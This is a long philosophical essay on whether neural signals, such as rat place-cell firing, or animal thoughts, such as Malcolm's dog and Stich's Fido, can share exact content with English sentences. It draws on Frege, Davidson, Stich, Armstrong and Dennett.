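# Whether a Neural Signal Can Mean Exactly What an English Expression Means

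## What it would mean for a signal and a sentence to have the same content

Neuroscientists record activity in animals' brains and then report, in English or another natural language, what that activity represents. Philosophers of mind do much the same when they discuss what an animal perceives. Their sentences are glosses, which purport to give the meaning of a neural signal much as an English sentence can give the meaning of a French one. Both cognitive science and the philosophy of language bear on whether such a gloss can be exact or only approximate. A bilingual speaker can check a translation from French, but no one can check a gloss of a rat's neural signal this way, because a rat is a non-linguistic system. This term covers any animal, brain mechanism or machine that neither uses a natural language nor learned from one.

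The rat hippocampus, a brain structure that supports memory and navigation, provides a well-studied case. Burgess (2014), in *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, recounts how John O'Keefe and John Dostrovsky recorded from the hippocampus of freely moving rats and found that 8 of 76 putative neurons responded to the animal's location. O'Keefe named them place cells. Each fires at a high rate when the rat enters one small part of its surroundings, the cell's place field, and stops firing elsewhere. O'Keefe himself used the language of speech to describe this, recalling in Scientific American's *How Your Brain Maps the World* that in one part of the box "the cell wouldn't say anything".

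Filimon (2015), in *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?*, suggests that when the cell fires, it might convey "I'm by the door." This interpretation applies whether the rat faces the door or has its back to it. Filimon contrasts it with "The door is by the window", which relates two landmarks without mentioning the animal. She argues against the popular view that place cells belong to a cognitive map, an internal layout of the surroundings that does not depend on the animal's viewpoint. On that view, as Burgess puts it, the cells represent the animal's current location in its environment. A matching English sentence would be something like "I am at this spot", which does not mention the door.

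Recordings provide evidence for translating a place cell's firing as "I'm by the door" and for translating it as "I am at this spot." When experimenters rotate the landmarks around an arena, the place fields rotate too, and Filimon infers that if the door in her example moves without the rat noticing, the cell will fire at the door's new position. That favours "I'm by the door." Yet Burgess also reports that place cells kept firing in the same places after O'Keefe removed the landmarks that had been controlling them. If the door is gone, the firing is a mistake if it means "I'm by the door" but may still be correct if it means "I am at this spot," and a record of when the cell fires is not enough to determine which it means.

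### Content, vehicle and format

The two glosses disagree about the signal's content, which is what it conveys about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* compares content in this sense to the contents of a newspaper, which are the information its stories convey, rather than the contents of a bucket, which are the things inside it. Such a content has a satisfaction condition, which is how the world must be for the representation to be correct. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) likewise treats a content as something that picks out a condition the world may or may not meet.

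If a signal has content, it must be possible for that content not to match the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. A brain state does the representing, its target is the newspaper, and its content is *cat*. Many philosophers think that nothing counts as a representation unless it can go wrong like this. For the place cell, the target is the rat's actual position, and the open question is what the cell conveys about it.

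The state of the brain is the vehicle, the physical thing that carries the content. Written and spoken sentences are vehicles too. Ink and sound waves have little in common, but nobody thinks that reading a sentence aloud changes its meaning. For the same reason, the fact that neurons are not words doesn't show that a gloss is wrong. A vehicle also doesn't have to resemble what it represents. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* notes that two place cells with adjacent fields in a room need not be adjacent in the hippocampus.

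Format is harder because the word has two uses. It is the way a representation is built and carries its content, for example as a sentence, a map or a varying quantity. Beck (2023), in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, points out that a claim about format may concern the vehicle or only the structure of the content. For example, a person who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F, a pattern the philosopher Gareth Evans called the generality constraint. Many philosophers assign sentence-like contents to thoughts because sentences recombine in the same way, but it does not follow that the brain contains anything sentence-like. Each thought could in principle have its own unstructured vehicle, or the pattern could emerge from a large neural network. Beck does think vehicles matter indirectly, because a vehicle's structure can explain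 why its content is structured as it is. But then a difference in content needs its own evidence, and a difference in vehicle is at most a clue to it.

Beck adds that a label, or index, should share the relevant structure of the things it indexes. Rational numbers index temperatures better than whole numbers do, because there is a third temperature between any two, but whole numbers are fine for the members of a basketball team. An English gloss is also an index, and it has a good deal of structure. Anyone who understands "I'm by the door" and "I'm by the window" can go on to understand "The door is by the window". If Filimon is right, place cells provide the rat with nothing that corresponds to that last sentence, so the gloss has structure that the signal lacks.

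### Three standards of sameness

How much of this matters depends on what "same content" requires. The least demanding standard is that the two representations have the same satisfaction conditions, meaning that they would be correct in exactly the same circumstances. The possible-worlds account of content, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, requires nothing more. It identifies a representation's content with the set of possible worlds (complete ways things might be) in which the representation is correct. On Filimon's gloss, the content of the place cell's firing would be the set of possible worlds in which the rat is near the door.

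Agreement in one laboratory is not enough to meet even this standard. Suppose the door is in the middle of the north wall. "I'm by the door" and "I'm by the middle of the north wall" will be true at exactly the same moments while the door stays there, but they can differ in truth if it is somewhere else. An experimenter can therefore distinguish the two glosses by moving the door, but not by any amount of passive recording.

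Sets of worlds are too coarse to capture some differences in content, though. An Escher drawing shows a staircase that descends in a loop back to its starting point. In the waterfall illusion, a stationary object seen after a waterfall appears both to move and to stay still. No possible world contains either scene, so the possible-worlds account gives both experiences the same content, the empty set, even though they are plainly experiences of different things.

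A more demanding standard therefore requires the same internal structure, or the same mode of presentation, which is the way a representation presents its object. On one of the two main accounts of this, named after Bertrand Russell, Russellian contents consist of the objects and properties that the representation is about. The content of "Frida is cold" is a structure made up of Frida and the property of being cold. A weaker version keeps the property and drops the individual, so the content is only that something is cold. In the rat's case, if an experimenter replaced the door with an exact duplicate, a content containing the original door would no longer fit the situation, but "there is a door near me" still would.

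Fregean contents, named after the German logician Gottlob Frege, are finer still. They are made up of modes of presentation of things rather than the things themselves, and one thing can have many modes of presentation. The standard example uses two old names for the planet Venus: Hesperus, the bright object in the evening sky, and Phosphorus, the bright object in the morning sky. If a name stands for the same object in every possible situation, as many philosophers believe, then "Hesperus is a planet" and "Phosphorus is a planet" are true in the same situations, so they have the same satisfaction conditions. They also have the same Russellian content, since both are made up of Venus and the property of being a planet. But an astronomer who didn't know that Hesperus and Phosphorus were the same object could rationally accept the first sentence and doubt the second, so for a Fregean the two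 sentences differ in content.

The word "door" raises the same issue for the place cell. People think of a door as something man-made that opens, shuts and leads somewhere. A rat may register it as a tall gap in a smooth surface, or as the source of a draught. Moving the door around the arena can't distinguish these possibilities, because all of these features move together. So the evidence behind Filimon's gloss helps identify which object the signal tracks, but provides hardly any information about how the signal presents it.

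Under the strictest standard, a signal and a sentence have the same content only if they play the same role in inference and action. The same conclusions must follow from both, and both must lead to the same behavior. Glossing the activity of a rat's place cells as "I'm by the door" fails this standard. An English speaker can deny that sentence, use it in an "if" clause, or infer from it that somebody is by the door, and no one has shown that place cells allow a rat to do anything similar. But two English speakers with different beliefs about what lies behind the door will also draw different conclusions from the sentence and act differently on it, and it would be perverse to deny that they can mean the same thing by it.

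Two states can differ in role and still have the same content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a content from the attitude a subject takes to it. If one person believes that the door is open and another merely hopes so, they behave differently even though their attitudes have the same content. Anyone who uses the role standard therefore has to say beforehand which parts of the role count. But dropping the standard would be a mistake, because we assign contents partly to make sense of behaviour. Bergman lists this among the things a theory of content has to account for, along with the possibility of error and the fact that representations carry information about what they represent.

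The ranking of the standards by strictness holds only where both representations concern the same surroundings. In different surroundings, two signals can play the same role but have different satisfaction conditions. Two physically identical rats in two identical boxes, for example, would have place cells that play the same role within their bodies, but one rat's signal would concern the door of the first box and the other's the door of the second. Philosophers call the kind of content that such replicas must share *narrow*, and many deny that narrow content is enough to determine what a representation refers to.

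### Frege's test and a creature that cannot assent

The astronomer's doubt illustrates a general test for differences in sense, Frege's term for this finer kind of meaning. In the version Speaks gives in *Individuating Fregean sense*, two sentences differ in sense if and only if someone who understands both, and is rational and reflective, could be unsure whether they have the same truth-value. Speaks calls such a person "ideal". These conditions are needed because a person with no German may be unsure about any two German sentences, and a drunk or exhausted person may be unsure about nearly anything. Under Evans's related principle, as Penco (2003) formulates it, two sentences express different thoughts if it is possible to understand both and coherently believe what one expresses while not believing what the other expresses. Evans's principle does not include the converse.

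The test requires a subject who understands both the signal and the sentence and who accepts or doubts them. A rat cannot meet either requirement, because it does not understand "I'm by the door". A neuroscientist understands the sentence, but she does not think *with* the rat's place cells. She observes their firing and interprets it. If she asks whether the firing and the sentence could differ in truth-value, she is comparing the sentence with her own interpretation of the firing, which is probably another English sentence.

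Speaks argues that the problem arises even before we consider rats. He uses Saul Kripke's example of Peter, who hears the name "Paderewski" once for a pianist and once for a statesman, and does not realise that they are the same man. Peter can sensibly wonder whether "Paderewski is Paderewski" is true, but Paul, who knows the facts, cannot. A Fregean must therefore apply the test to particular utterances rather than to sentences in general. But when one person's doubt is used to show something about another person's utterances, the two people are considering different sounds or ink marks, so their utterances must correspond in some way. Speaks calls the required relation R.

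Suppose R does not guarantee sameness of sense. Then an utterance *s* could correspond under R to two others, *t* and *u*, that an ideal subject thinks could differ in truth-value. By the test, whatever corresponds to *t* differs in sense from whatever corresponds to *u*. Since *s* corresponds to both, *s* differs in sense from itself, which is absurd. So R must guarantee sameness of sense. But then nobody can apply the test across two thinkers without already knowing when their utterances have the same sense, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

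A defender of Frege might reply that people are usually good at judging when two speakers mean the same thing, and are entitled to rely on those judgements. Speaks answers that it is hard for a Fregean to argue this, because in a case like Peter's the Fregean has to overrule those judgements. Even if the reply works for human speakers, it doesn't work for rats, because there is no established practice of conversation between people and place cells to rely on.

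Frege also set out a purely logical criterion in a 1906 letter to Edmund Husserl. Roughly, two sentences express the same thought if supposing one true and the other false leads to a contradiction by logic alone. Sander (2016), in *Freges Kriterien der Sinngleichheit*, distinguishes this criterion from a psychological test of the kind just described and argues that the logical one was Frege's official view. The logical test does not depend on what anyone could doubt, but it does not help with the place cell, because logic operates on premises, and a burst of spikes becomes a premise only after someone has assigned it a logical form.

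Frege's idea still has a more modest use. Speaks allows that the test can apply where a single subject considers both items, and one can compare two signals inside one rat. Filimon describes maze experiments in which rats plan routes to food. A place cell may fire when the rat runs through a spot in one direction and stay silent when it runs back. By itself, this difference in brain states is only a difference of vehicle. But suppose the rat had learned on the way up that a spot held food and then, coming back, behaved as though it had never been there. That would look rather like Peter with his two Paderewskis. Such an experiment would be evidence about how finely the rat's signals present places to the rat, but it would not show whether any of those presentations is the one that goes with the English word "door".

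### Vague words, and words that depend on context

The word "by" is vague, so the English sentence is not the fixed standard for the signal that it has so far been taken to be. Something half a metre from the door is surely "by" it, and something five metres away in a small room surely is not, but there is no distance at which the sentence clearly switches from true to false. Bergman gives "tall", "heap" and "bald" as the usual examples of such vagueness. Many philosophers hold that the meaning of these words is unsettled. Others, following Timothy Williamson, think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know.

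Place fields have blurred edges, as the word "by" does, but the blurring comes from different sources. In big brown bats, according to a study that Filimon discusses, place fields are small immediately after an echolocating call and spread out as the echo information fades. The word "by" does not become vaguer as more time passes since the speaker last looked at the door. The word and the signal can be imprecise about different cases, so the fact that both are imprecise doesn't show that they match.

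The word "I" raises another problem. The rat cannot utter Filimon's sentence, and if Filimon utters it, it is about Filimon, so a reader has to imagine the rat saying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with three people who each hear a sound. The first hears it from the left. The second, who faces the first, hears the same sound from the right, although it comes from the same spot. The third is on the other side of the world and hears a similar sound from the left. The first two hearers would share a content if contents contained only places, whereas the first and third would share one if contents contained only directions. Philosophers call words like "I", "here", "now" and "to the left" indexical because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when, and some perceptual contents seem to need them.

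It is less clear that the rat's signal contains anything corresponding to "I". The gloss assumes that place cells in a rat's head never fire for the position of another rat's body. If so, the signal is always about the same animal and may not need to represent which animal that is. An English sentence needs a subject anyway. It also needs a tense, which the recordings make difficult to justify. Place cells become active again during sleep, which Filimon interprets as the animal dreaming of a place or remembering it. A rat asleep in its home cage is not by the door, so either the signal is false, or it carries the same content under a different attitude, as when a person imagines being by the door, or its content never included "now". Translating the signal into the present tense, as "I'm by the door", chooses among these explanations without argument.

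A claim of exact equivalence therefore has to be about a sentence as a particular speaker uses it at a particular time, and it has to specify how to treat borderline cases. Otherwise, a better choice of English words might remove a mismatch.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Disagreements over a gloss often conflate three issues. One is whether the signal has any content at all. Place cells carry a great deal of information. According to *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, scientists can accurately estimate a rat's position from only 50 cells recorded at once. The paper then asks whether the cells meet the criteria for representing anything, and it is right to treat this as a further question. A car in the driveway may lead you to believe that your neighbour is at home. If she is out, only your belief is wrong. The car has no satisfaction condition,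 however reliably its presence correlates with hers. Someone who thinks that place cells have content needs a reason to class them with your belief rather than with the car.

A second issue is whether the signal has only one content. Bergman separates a theory that assigns a signal no content from one that assigns it several, and only the second makes the signal's meaning indeterminate. The best-known candidate for such indeterminacy is the frog's prey signal, which various authors have taken to mean *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*. The philosopher Charles Travis raises a related doubt about human perception. If you see Sid and Pia touch hands at dinner, you may take them to be having an affair, or you may take the scene some other way. On Travis's view, the experience only presents you with Sid, Pia and the table. Satisfaction conditions depend on how you take the scene, and nothing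 in the experience makes one way of taking it correct. If the same is true of the rat, "I'm by the door" and "I am at this spot" would be two ways for an observer to take the firing, and no fact about the cell alone would favour either.

Whether English can express the content is a third issue, and it doesn't depend in any simple way on the other two. A signal could have one definite content that no English sentence expresses, or several contents that English expresses easily. Beck (2019) compares characterising animal thought in words to describing the *Mona Lisa*, which can be done only approximately. Crelier (2020) argues instead that language can express what animals think, using Daniel Dennett's distinction between expressing a thought and describing it. That distinction matters for place cells whoever is right. "This cell fires when the rat is within twenty centimetres of the door"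 could be a fully accurate description of a signal, even if what the signal conveys to the rat need not involve cells, centimetres or rats.

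## Arguments from what we can say about animal thought

In the early 1970s the philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a neighbour's cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, so it runs to the oak, paws at the trunk and barks up into the branches. Almost anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak. That thought would be mistaken, so the dog's state seems to meet a condition many philosophers set for having content, which is that the state can be wrong. Even so, Donald Davidson, Stephen Stich and Daniel Dennett all gave reasons to doubt that "the cat is up the oak" is exactly what the dog thinks.

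These arguments are mainly about belief, which belongs to a whole animal rather than to a cell. But anyone who states in English what a neural signal means uses the same vocabulary, and if the word "oak" doesn't fit a dog's thought, it is unlikely to fit one of the brain events behind that thought. The arguments differ in how much they would prove. One might show that the dog's state has no content, another that its content is vague, and another only that English has no words for it.

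### What it takes to think about a tree

Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), proposes that a creature is rational if it has propositional attitudes, states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is the case. He asks whether Malcolm's dog has any. Suppose the oak is both the oldest tree in sight and the tree the cat climbed the last time the dog chased it. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, and does it think that the cat went up the same tree as last time? In a person these would be different beliefs, as with Hesperus and Phosphorus, and we could find out which the person held by asking a few questions. If the dog ran straight to the tree from the last chase without watching the cat, that might be some evidence for "the same tree as last time". But it is hard to imagine any behaviour that would favour "the oldest tree in sight".

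One way round the problem is to reword the report as "The dog thinks, with respect to the oak, that the cat went up it", which doesn't specify how the dog thinks of the oak. Davidson objected, according to a summary on the blog Notes from the Wired, that the new wording still assumes the dog can pick out the oak, so one can ask what the dog takes it to be. If the dog takes it to be a tree, it must know some general facts about trees, for example that they grow, need soil and water, and can burn. Without beliefs of this kind, there is no reason to count the dog's belief as a belief about a tree.

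Davidson had already defended the underlying principle in "Thought and Talk" (1975), in a passage that Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, quotes at length. He argues that what a belief is about depends on its place among many other beliefs, most of them true. As an example, he asks whether some ancient people really believed that the earth was flat. The earth is one of several large, cool, solid bodies that circle a very large, hot star, and someone who believed none of this may not have been thinking about the earth. Davidson leaves the question open, because his point that "too much mistake simply blurs the focus" only requires that we should be less sure of the answer.

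Applied to Malcolm's dog, the argument runs as follows.

1. The dog believes that the cat is up a tree only if it has the concept of a tree.
2. Nobody has that concept without having many true general beliefs about trees.
3. Nothing the dog does gives us reason to credit it with those beliefs.
4. So we have no reason to describe its belief as a belief about a tree, and the same goes for "cat" and for any other word we might try.
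5. So no English sentence gives the content of the dog's belief.

All five steps could be true of a dog that has a definite belief for which English has no sentence. To conclude that the dog has no beliefs, Davidson needs his wider theory of mind, which Roskies calls interpretationism in *Davidson on Believers*. On this theory, a creature has propositional attitudes because someone can interpret it as having them, and there is no gap between our best judgements about its beliefs and the truth about them. So if every candidate sentence fails to state the dog's belief, the dog has no such belief. Someone who thinks that beliefs are states inside the head, which we may or may not be able to put into words, can accept step 5 and still hold that the dog has a belief.

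Roskies argues that even an interpretationist should not be so quick to deny that the dog has beliefs. An interpreter assigns whatever beliefs and desires make best sense of a creature's behaviour, and much of what dogs do makes sense in this way. Davidson would not deny that a person who stayed silent had beliefs. He might reply that speech is the best evidence of belief, but that would not make it the only evidence. A rash helps a doctor diagnose Lyme disease, even though some patients never develop one and many people with rashes have something else.

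Davidson also has an argument that doesn't depend on the choice of words. Suppose the dog notices the cat in the maple. According to Davidson, the dog can be surprised in the relevant sense only if it grasps that its earlier belief was false. That requires the concept of belief, which he thinks only a language user can have. Roskies regards this as his strongest argument, but she finds that "concept of belief" has several meanings. It may mean the understanding that psychologists look for when they test whether a child knows that other people can have false beliefs, a mere sense that the world is independent of oneself, or something in between, the ability to attribute mental states. She argues that at least one premise is false on each meaning, and that the premises are all true only if the meaning changes partway through. If the argument did work, it would show that the dog has no beliefs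 at all, which wouldn't help us judge how closely "tree" or "cat" fits a state that does have content.

### How many beliefs does a concept need?

The second premise of the argument from the network is the easiest to challenge. Some beliefs about trees seem necessary for having the concept of a tree, but Davidson doesn't say which ones or how many. In *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, Byrne (2021) gives examples of beliefs about dogs "as such" that include the belief that dogs bark and the belief that dogs are Martian robots. A person with the second belief would be wildly wrong about what dogs are, but his belief would still be about dogs. If someone can have a concept despite an error that large, he may also have it despite a good deal of ignorance, and not knowing that trees need water seems minor by comparison.

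One difficulty with this reply is that people can often think about something they hardly understand because other people understand it better. In a later work, Stich says that he can believe that wallabies are marsupials although he cannot tell wallabies from other animals shaped like kangaroos. The way other English speakers use "wallaby" helps to settle which animals his belief is about. A dog belongs to no community of speakers, so its own perceptions, memories and habits must settle what its thoughts are about. A person who knows as little about trees as a dog does might therefore have the concept of a tree when the dog does not.

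The dog might still meet a lower requirement. Suppose it expects the cat to stay up the tree for a while, looks for it in the branches rather than behind the trunk, and goes round the tree when something blocks its view. These expectations connect the cat, the tree and the direction "up" in a way that matters for catching cats, even if the dog knows very little about trees as plants. Glock (2000), in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, defends a similar position. He accepts that Davidson's points about concepts and networks of belief limit what animals can think, but he denies that they rule out simple thoughts. He adds that reporting even a simple animal thought in human language is somewhat incongruous, because our words have conceptual connections that go beyond anything in the animal's behaviour. On this account, reporting the dog's thought as "The cat is up the oak" attributes too much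 to the dog but is still partly correct.

Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that we can say a dog expects his master to beat him, but not that he expects his master to beat him tomorrow. This fits Glock's position better than Davidson's. A dog's behaviour can show what it expects now, but it is much less clear what the dog could do to show that it expects something to happen tomorrow. A Florida State University page, *Donald Davidson*, suggests reading "Rational Animals" as an explanation and defence of Wittgenstein's remark, but Davidson's argument rules out both expectations, since the concept of a master also needs a background of other beliefs.

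### Stich's dog and the missing concept of a bone

Stich considers a dog, Fido, who sees his master bury a meaty bone in the yard and then paws at the spot. He begins with the case for saying that Fido has beliefs. When we explain behaviour, we treat beliefs as states that arise from perception and inference and combine with desires to produce action. Suppose a man sees his wife put beer in the refrigerator and, hours later, gets one while eating salty chips. It is almost impossible to explain this without mentioning what he wants and believes. Much the same story could be told about a dog. Given the evolutionary links between dogs and people, Stich finds it hard to believe that such explanations could work for people but not for dogs.

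He then argues the other side, that we should not say Fido has beliefs about bones. Fido has no idea where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would show no interest in the bones of the middle ear or the collar bone of a blue whale, but he might well chew a realistic plastic bone covered in flavoured soy protein, and nobody could explain the difference to him. We would not say that a human being this ignorant about bones had beliefs about them. Malcolm's dog is in the same position if it would chase a mechanical cat with the right shape and smell.

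Stich thinks this happens because we are comfortable assigning a specific content to a belief only when the believer shares much of our network of beliefs on the subject. As he points out, if most of our beliefs are true, this comes to nearly the same thing as Davidson's requirement of a background of true beliefs. But Stich's version also covers a creature that has no false beliefs and merely lacks too many of ours. Malcolm's dog is wrong about where the cat is, but its trouble with trees in general is more that it lacks beliefs about them than that it has false ones.

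In 1973 the Australian philosopher David Armstrong argued that we can attribute a belief to an animal without giving the belief's exact content. On his view, when we say that a dog believes that the cat is up the oak, we mean that the dog has one concept that picks out the same animal as our words "the cat", another that picks out the same tree as "the oak", and a third that applies to much the same pairs of things as "up". Armstrong thought that it might take generations of animal psychologists to find out the exact content.

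The first of Stich's two objections is that belief reports in ordinary English don't allow us to swap one description for another that applies to the same people. Jones may believe that the department chairman is going to audit his class. Suppose the people who are going to audit it happen to be exactly those who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. It doesn't follow that Jones believes the chairman has seen a panda born. But Stich admits this problem is superficial, since Armstrong could introduce a new verb, "believes*", that does allow such substitutions.

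His second objection is that the generations of research would not help. Even if psychologists discovered exactly which combination of shape, surface chemistry and other properties makes Fido respond to something as a bone, we still couldn't say, "Fido believes that there is an object in front of him with these properties", because the list would involve geometry and organic chemistry, which Fido doesn't know. We couldn't go back to "bone" either, so we would never find the exact sentence that Armstrong expected.

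That is a good objection to Armstrong's optimism, but it doesn't affect the more useful half of his proposal. Stich defines "believes*" so that the dog can believe* something only if some sentence gives the exact content of its belief. Armstrong's own account mentions the dog's concepts, and a concept could pick out a cat whether or not any sentence expresses it. On that account, we can state a satisfaction condition without knowing how the dog thinks of cats. Malcolm's dog is right if that cat is up that oak, and it is wrong because the cat is up the maple. This matters because Stich goes on to claim that a belief whose content we cannot specify has no obvious conditions of truth or falsity, and that this makes it hard to make sense of rational inference too.

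*Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001), a doctoral dissertation, turns to theories on which content is not linguistic. On one of these, Robert Stalnaker's possible-worlds account, the dog's belief would be the set of worlds in which the cat is up the oak. Nothing in the dog needs to correspond to the word "oak" for this to be the right set. But someone still has to decide which unusual worlds belong in the set. In one such world, the cat has gone home and there is a mechanical cat in the oak that the dog would treat in just the same way. English speakers would say the dog was wrong, because a mechanical cat isn't a cat, but it is not obvious that the dog's belief excludes it. So the English sentence may agree with the belief in every case the dog will ever meet and still not match it exactly.

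Unlike Davidson, Stich does not conclude that a creature has no beliefs if we can't say what it believes. He imagines a scientist in the distant future who is teaching students a theory unlike anything known today. We would have no sentence for what she believes, but it would be perverse to say that she believes nothing. Yet a belief whose content nobody can specify is also very odd. Stich thinks that our ordinary concept of belief combines a role in producing behaviour with a content that we can express. The beliefs of the people around us have both, while dogs have states that play the role but have no content we can express. Stich regards content as one of the more central features of belief. But he calls the question of whether animals have beliefs moot, and borrows his young son's answer ("A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't."), because he thinks that the ordinary concept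 does not settle whether a state without expressible content still counts as a belief.

In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen list Stich's paper among those that take the absence of language to show that animals have no beliefs. That description fits one side of his dilemma but not his conclusion. *Why believe in contentless beliefs?* holds that the most basic kind of belief does not represent anything. Stich's position is different, because his argument concerns what speakers can specify, and the dog's state may well represent the cat's location even if speakers cannot specify how.

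### Similarity in place of identity

Stich's example of the future scientist raises a general problem for arguments from networks of belief. A botanist, a timber merchant and a four-year-old have very different beliefs about oaks. If two thinkers had to share a whole network of beliefs to share a thought, these three could never all believe that the cat is up the oak. Davidson could reply that he requires only enough true beliefs, not identical networks, and that even the four-year-old has enough. That would allow people with different beliefs to communicate, but Davidson would still have to say how many true beliefs are enough.

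In *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stich argues that there is no exact point at which a person gains or loses a belief. He describes a woman, Mrs. T, who once believed that President McKinley was assassinated and then gradually lost her memory. She could still repeat the sentence after she had lost nearly everything that gave it meaning for her. At the start she had the same belief as anyone else who knew about McKinley, and by the end she did not, but there was no moment at which she lost it. Stich also asks how much physics his son must learn before he believes that E = mc². The description becomes more appropriate as his son learns more, but no particular lesson makes it true.

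Stich concludes that what philosophers call identity of content is really similarity, which comes in degrees. Roughly, when I say that the dog believes that the cat is up the oak, I act out the assertion "The cat is up the oak" and claim that the dog is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead me to make that assertion sincerely. Two beliefs can be similar in their causes and effects, in the other beliefs that surround them, or in what they refer to. The dog's belief resembles mine in some of its causes and effects, since both of us would look up into the branches. The surrounding beliefs are much less similar. Stich defines similarity of reference by the words that people use to express their beliefs, so it can't strictly apply to a dog. He allows for something like it, because a dog's concept may have a history that links it to a particular object.

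Which similarities matter depends on the conversation. The Soviet Union was more like Canada if the topic was climate and more like Cuba if the topic was politics. Stich applies this to a dog that has chased a squirrel out of sight and is barking at the foot of an oak. If someone asks why the dog is barking, it is natural and true to say that he believes the squirrel is up the tree. If a sceptic then asks whether the dog knows that squirrels are animals, or would notice if this one were a machine, the same sentence begins to sound false, because the standard of comparison has changed. Stich now rejects his earlier verdict that the question is moot. Some ordinary English reports of animal belief are true of an animal in some conversations and false of the same animal in others.

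These reports need not be vague, because context can make a particular use of a vague word precise. Stich's example is "similar". A gallery visitor who says that a Velázquez portrait is very similar to a Rembrandt is speaking loosely, but an expert who says the same about a Rembrandt and a forgery, after examining both under a microscope, is using the word precisely. In the same way, people studying how dogs chase cats could agree on a strict standard for "The dog thinks the cat is up the oak" that covers where the dog will look, how long it will wait and what will make it give up. The sentence would then fit the dog very well by that standard, without being exact in any sense that doesn't depend on a standard.

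The drawback of this account is that every report contains a hidden comparison with the person who makes it. If a forester and a small child both say that the dog thinks the cat is up the tree, each is comparing the dog's mind with their own. Stich accepts this as an account of everyday talk, and it is one of his reasons for thinking that the everyday notion of belief has no place in a mature cognitive science. A neuroscientist does not have to go that far. She can specify in which respects, and how closely, the dog's state resembles an English speaker's, so that other people can check her claim without knowing what she believes about trees.

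Before Stich wrote about play-acting, W. V. Quine described a speaker as imagining himself into a mouse's state of mind and then saying what would come naturally there. Quine considered this a dramatic idiom with no firm standards. Bennett (1988) disagrees, arguing in *Thoughtful Brutes* that inferences from an animal's behaviour to its beliefs can be disciplined. One of his examples is a finding by Peter Marler and his colleagues that a young rooster that sees an apparent predator sounds the alarm most readily when the neighbouring cage holds a hen of its own kind. It is less likely to call if the neighbour is male, and almost never calls if the cage is empty. Bennett points out that this could be a fixed response to seeing a predator and a hen at once. He asks whether the bird would also respond to indirect evidence that a female was there, and whether experience could change what it treats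 as evidence.

Bennett asks whether the calls are intentional, but similar questions would be useful about the dog under the oak. Suppose the dog has learned that a certain bell signals the cat. If it runs to the maple at once when it hears the bell from there, and does the same when it picks up the cat's scent on the trunk, then "The dog thinks the cat is over there" explains why different kinds of evidence have the same effect. A list of separate stimuli would not explain this. Such behaviour would be good evidence that the dog keeps track of the cat, but it would not show that the dog thinks of the cat as a cat.

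### Dennett on expressing a thought and describing it

Dennett's argument in *Content and Consciousness* (1969) is closer to the neuroscientist's problem than Davidson's or Stich's, because it starts from events in the nervous system rather than from sentences about beliefs. He proposed that we assign content to a neural event by looking at the stimulation that produces it and the behaviour it leads to, and asking whether that behaviour is appropriate. Suppose the sight of a cat climbing out of reach normally produces a certain event in a dog's brain, and this event normally makes the dog bark up at the branches. We could reasonably gloss the event as "The cat went up there". This gloss is an interpretation that we add to the physiology. It helps us see why the connection is useful to the dog, but a complete physiological theory could predict the barking without it.

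On Dennett's account, any English description of what a dog's brain event means has to be imprecise. The dog's brain distinguishes things according to the dog's senses and needs, while English distinguishes them according to the interests of its speakers, so there is no reason to expect the two sets of distinctions to coincide. Dennett gives the example of a dog that is offered a piece of beefsteak. He remarks that English has no word for what the dog recognises it as, and that this should not surprise us. His immediate point is that English has the wrong vocabulary for describing the content of the dog's brain events, and he doesn't conclude that they have none.

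If vocabulary were the only problem, we could invent a word. Stich tries "furrel", which applies to squirrels and to everything else that Fido treats in the same way. But when Fido chases something that only looks and smells like a squirrel, Stich finds no comfortable way to decide whether the dog wrongly believes it is a squirrel or rightly believes it is a furrel. On the first reading, Fido makes mistakes that he has no means of discovering, and on the second he can never be wrong about what he is chasing, although he can still be wrong about which tree it went up. Inventing words cannot settle which content Fido's belief has, so some of the imprecision may lie in that content and not only in English.

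*Kinds of Minds* (Dennett, 1996) distinguishes expressing a thought from describing it, which helps to separate these problems. To express the dog's thought, we would need a sentence with the same content, but to describe it we only need to state facts about it, using any concepts we like. We could say which things the dog responds to as cats, how long it remembers a chase, which discoveries would send it to another tree, and which molecules its nose detects, even if the dog has no concept of a molecule.

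This limits what Stich's objection to Armstrong shows. Stich is right that the list of shapes and chemicals doesn't express Fido's belief, since it cannot complete the sentence "Fido believes that …". But it doesn't follow, as he claims, that research into animals' concepts will be no help in specifying the content of their beliefs. A list of what Fido treats as a bone rules out many proposed contents and shows where the word "bone" doesn't match his concept. It gives us much more information than a phrase like "the first thing Fido thought this morning", which picks out a thought without describing its content.

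For Dennett, once such a description is complete, there is nothing more to learn about what the dog thinks. Someone who accepts Frege's modes of presentation may feel that something is still missing, because a reader can learn all about the way a dog thinks of a cat without being able to think of a cat in that way. That may be so, but a reader with a poor sense of smell can also study how a perfumer tells two scents apart without being able to think of the scents as the perfumer does. The gap would stop the description from having the same content as the thought, but it would not make anything in the description false or imprecise.

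Danón (2016), in *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística*, considers two reasons why words might fail to express an animal's thought. The content may be unfamiliar to us, or the thought may have a different format from a sentence, which is the explanation Beck prefers. Danón argues that each explanation is right for some cases. A long description or a well-chosen new word should bring us closer to what the animal thinks when the problem is unfamiliar content, but adding more words may not help when the problem is format.

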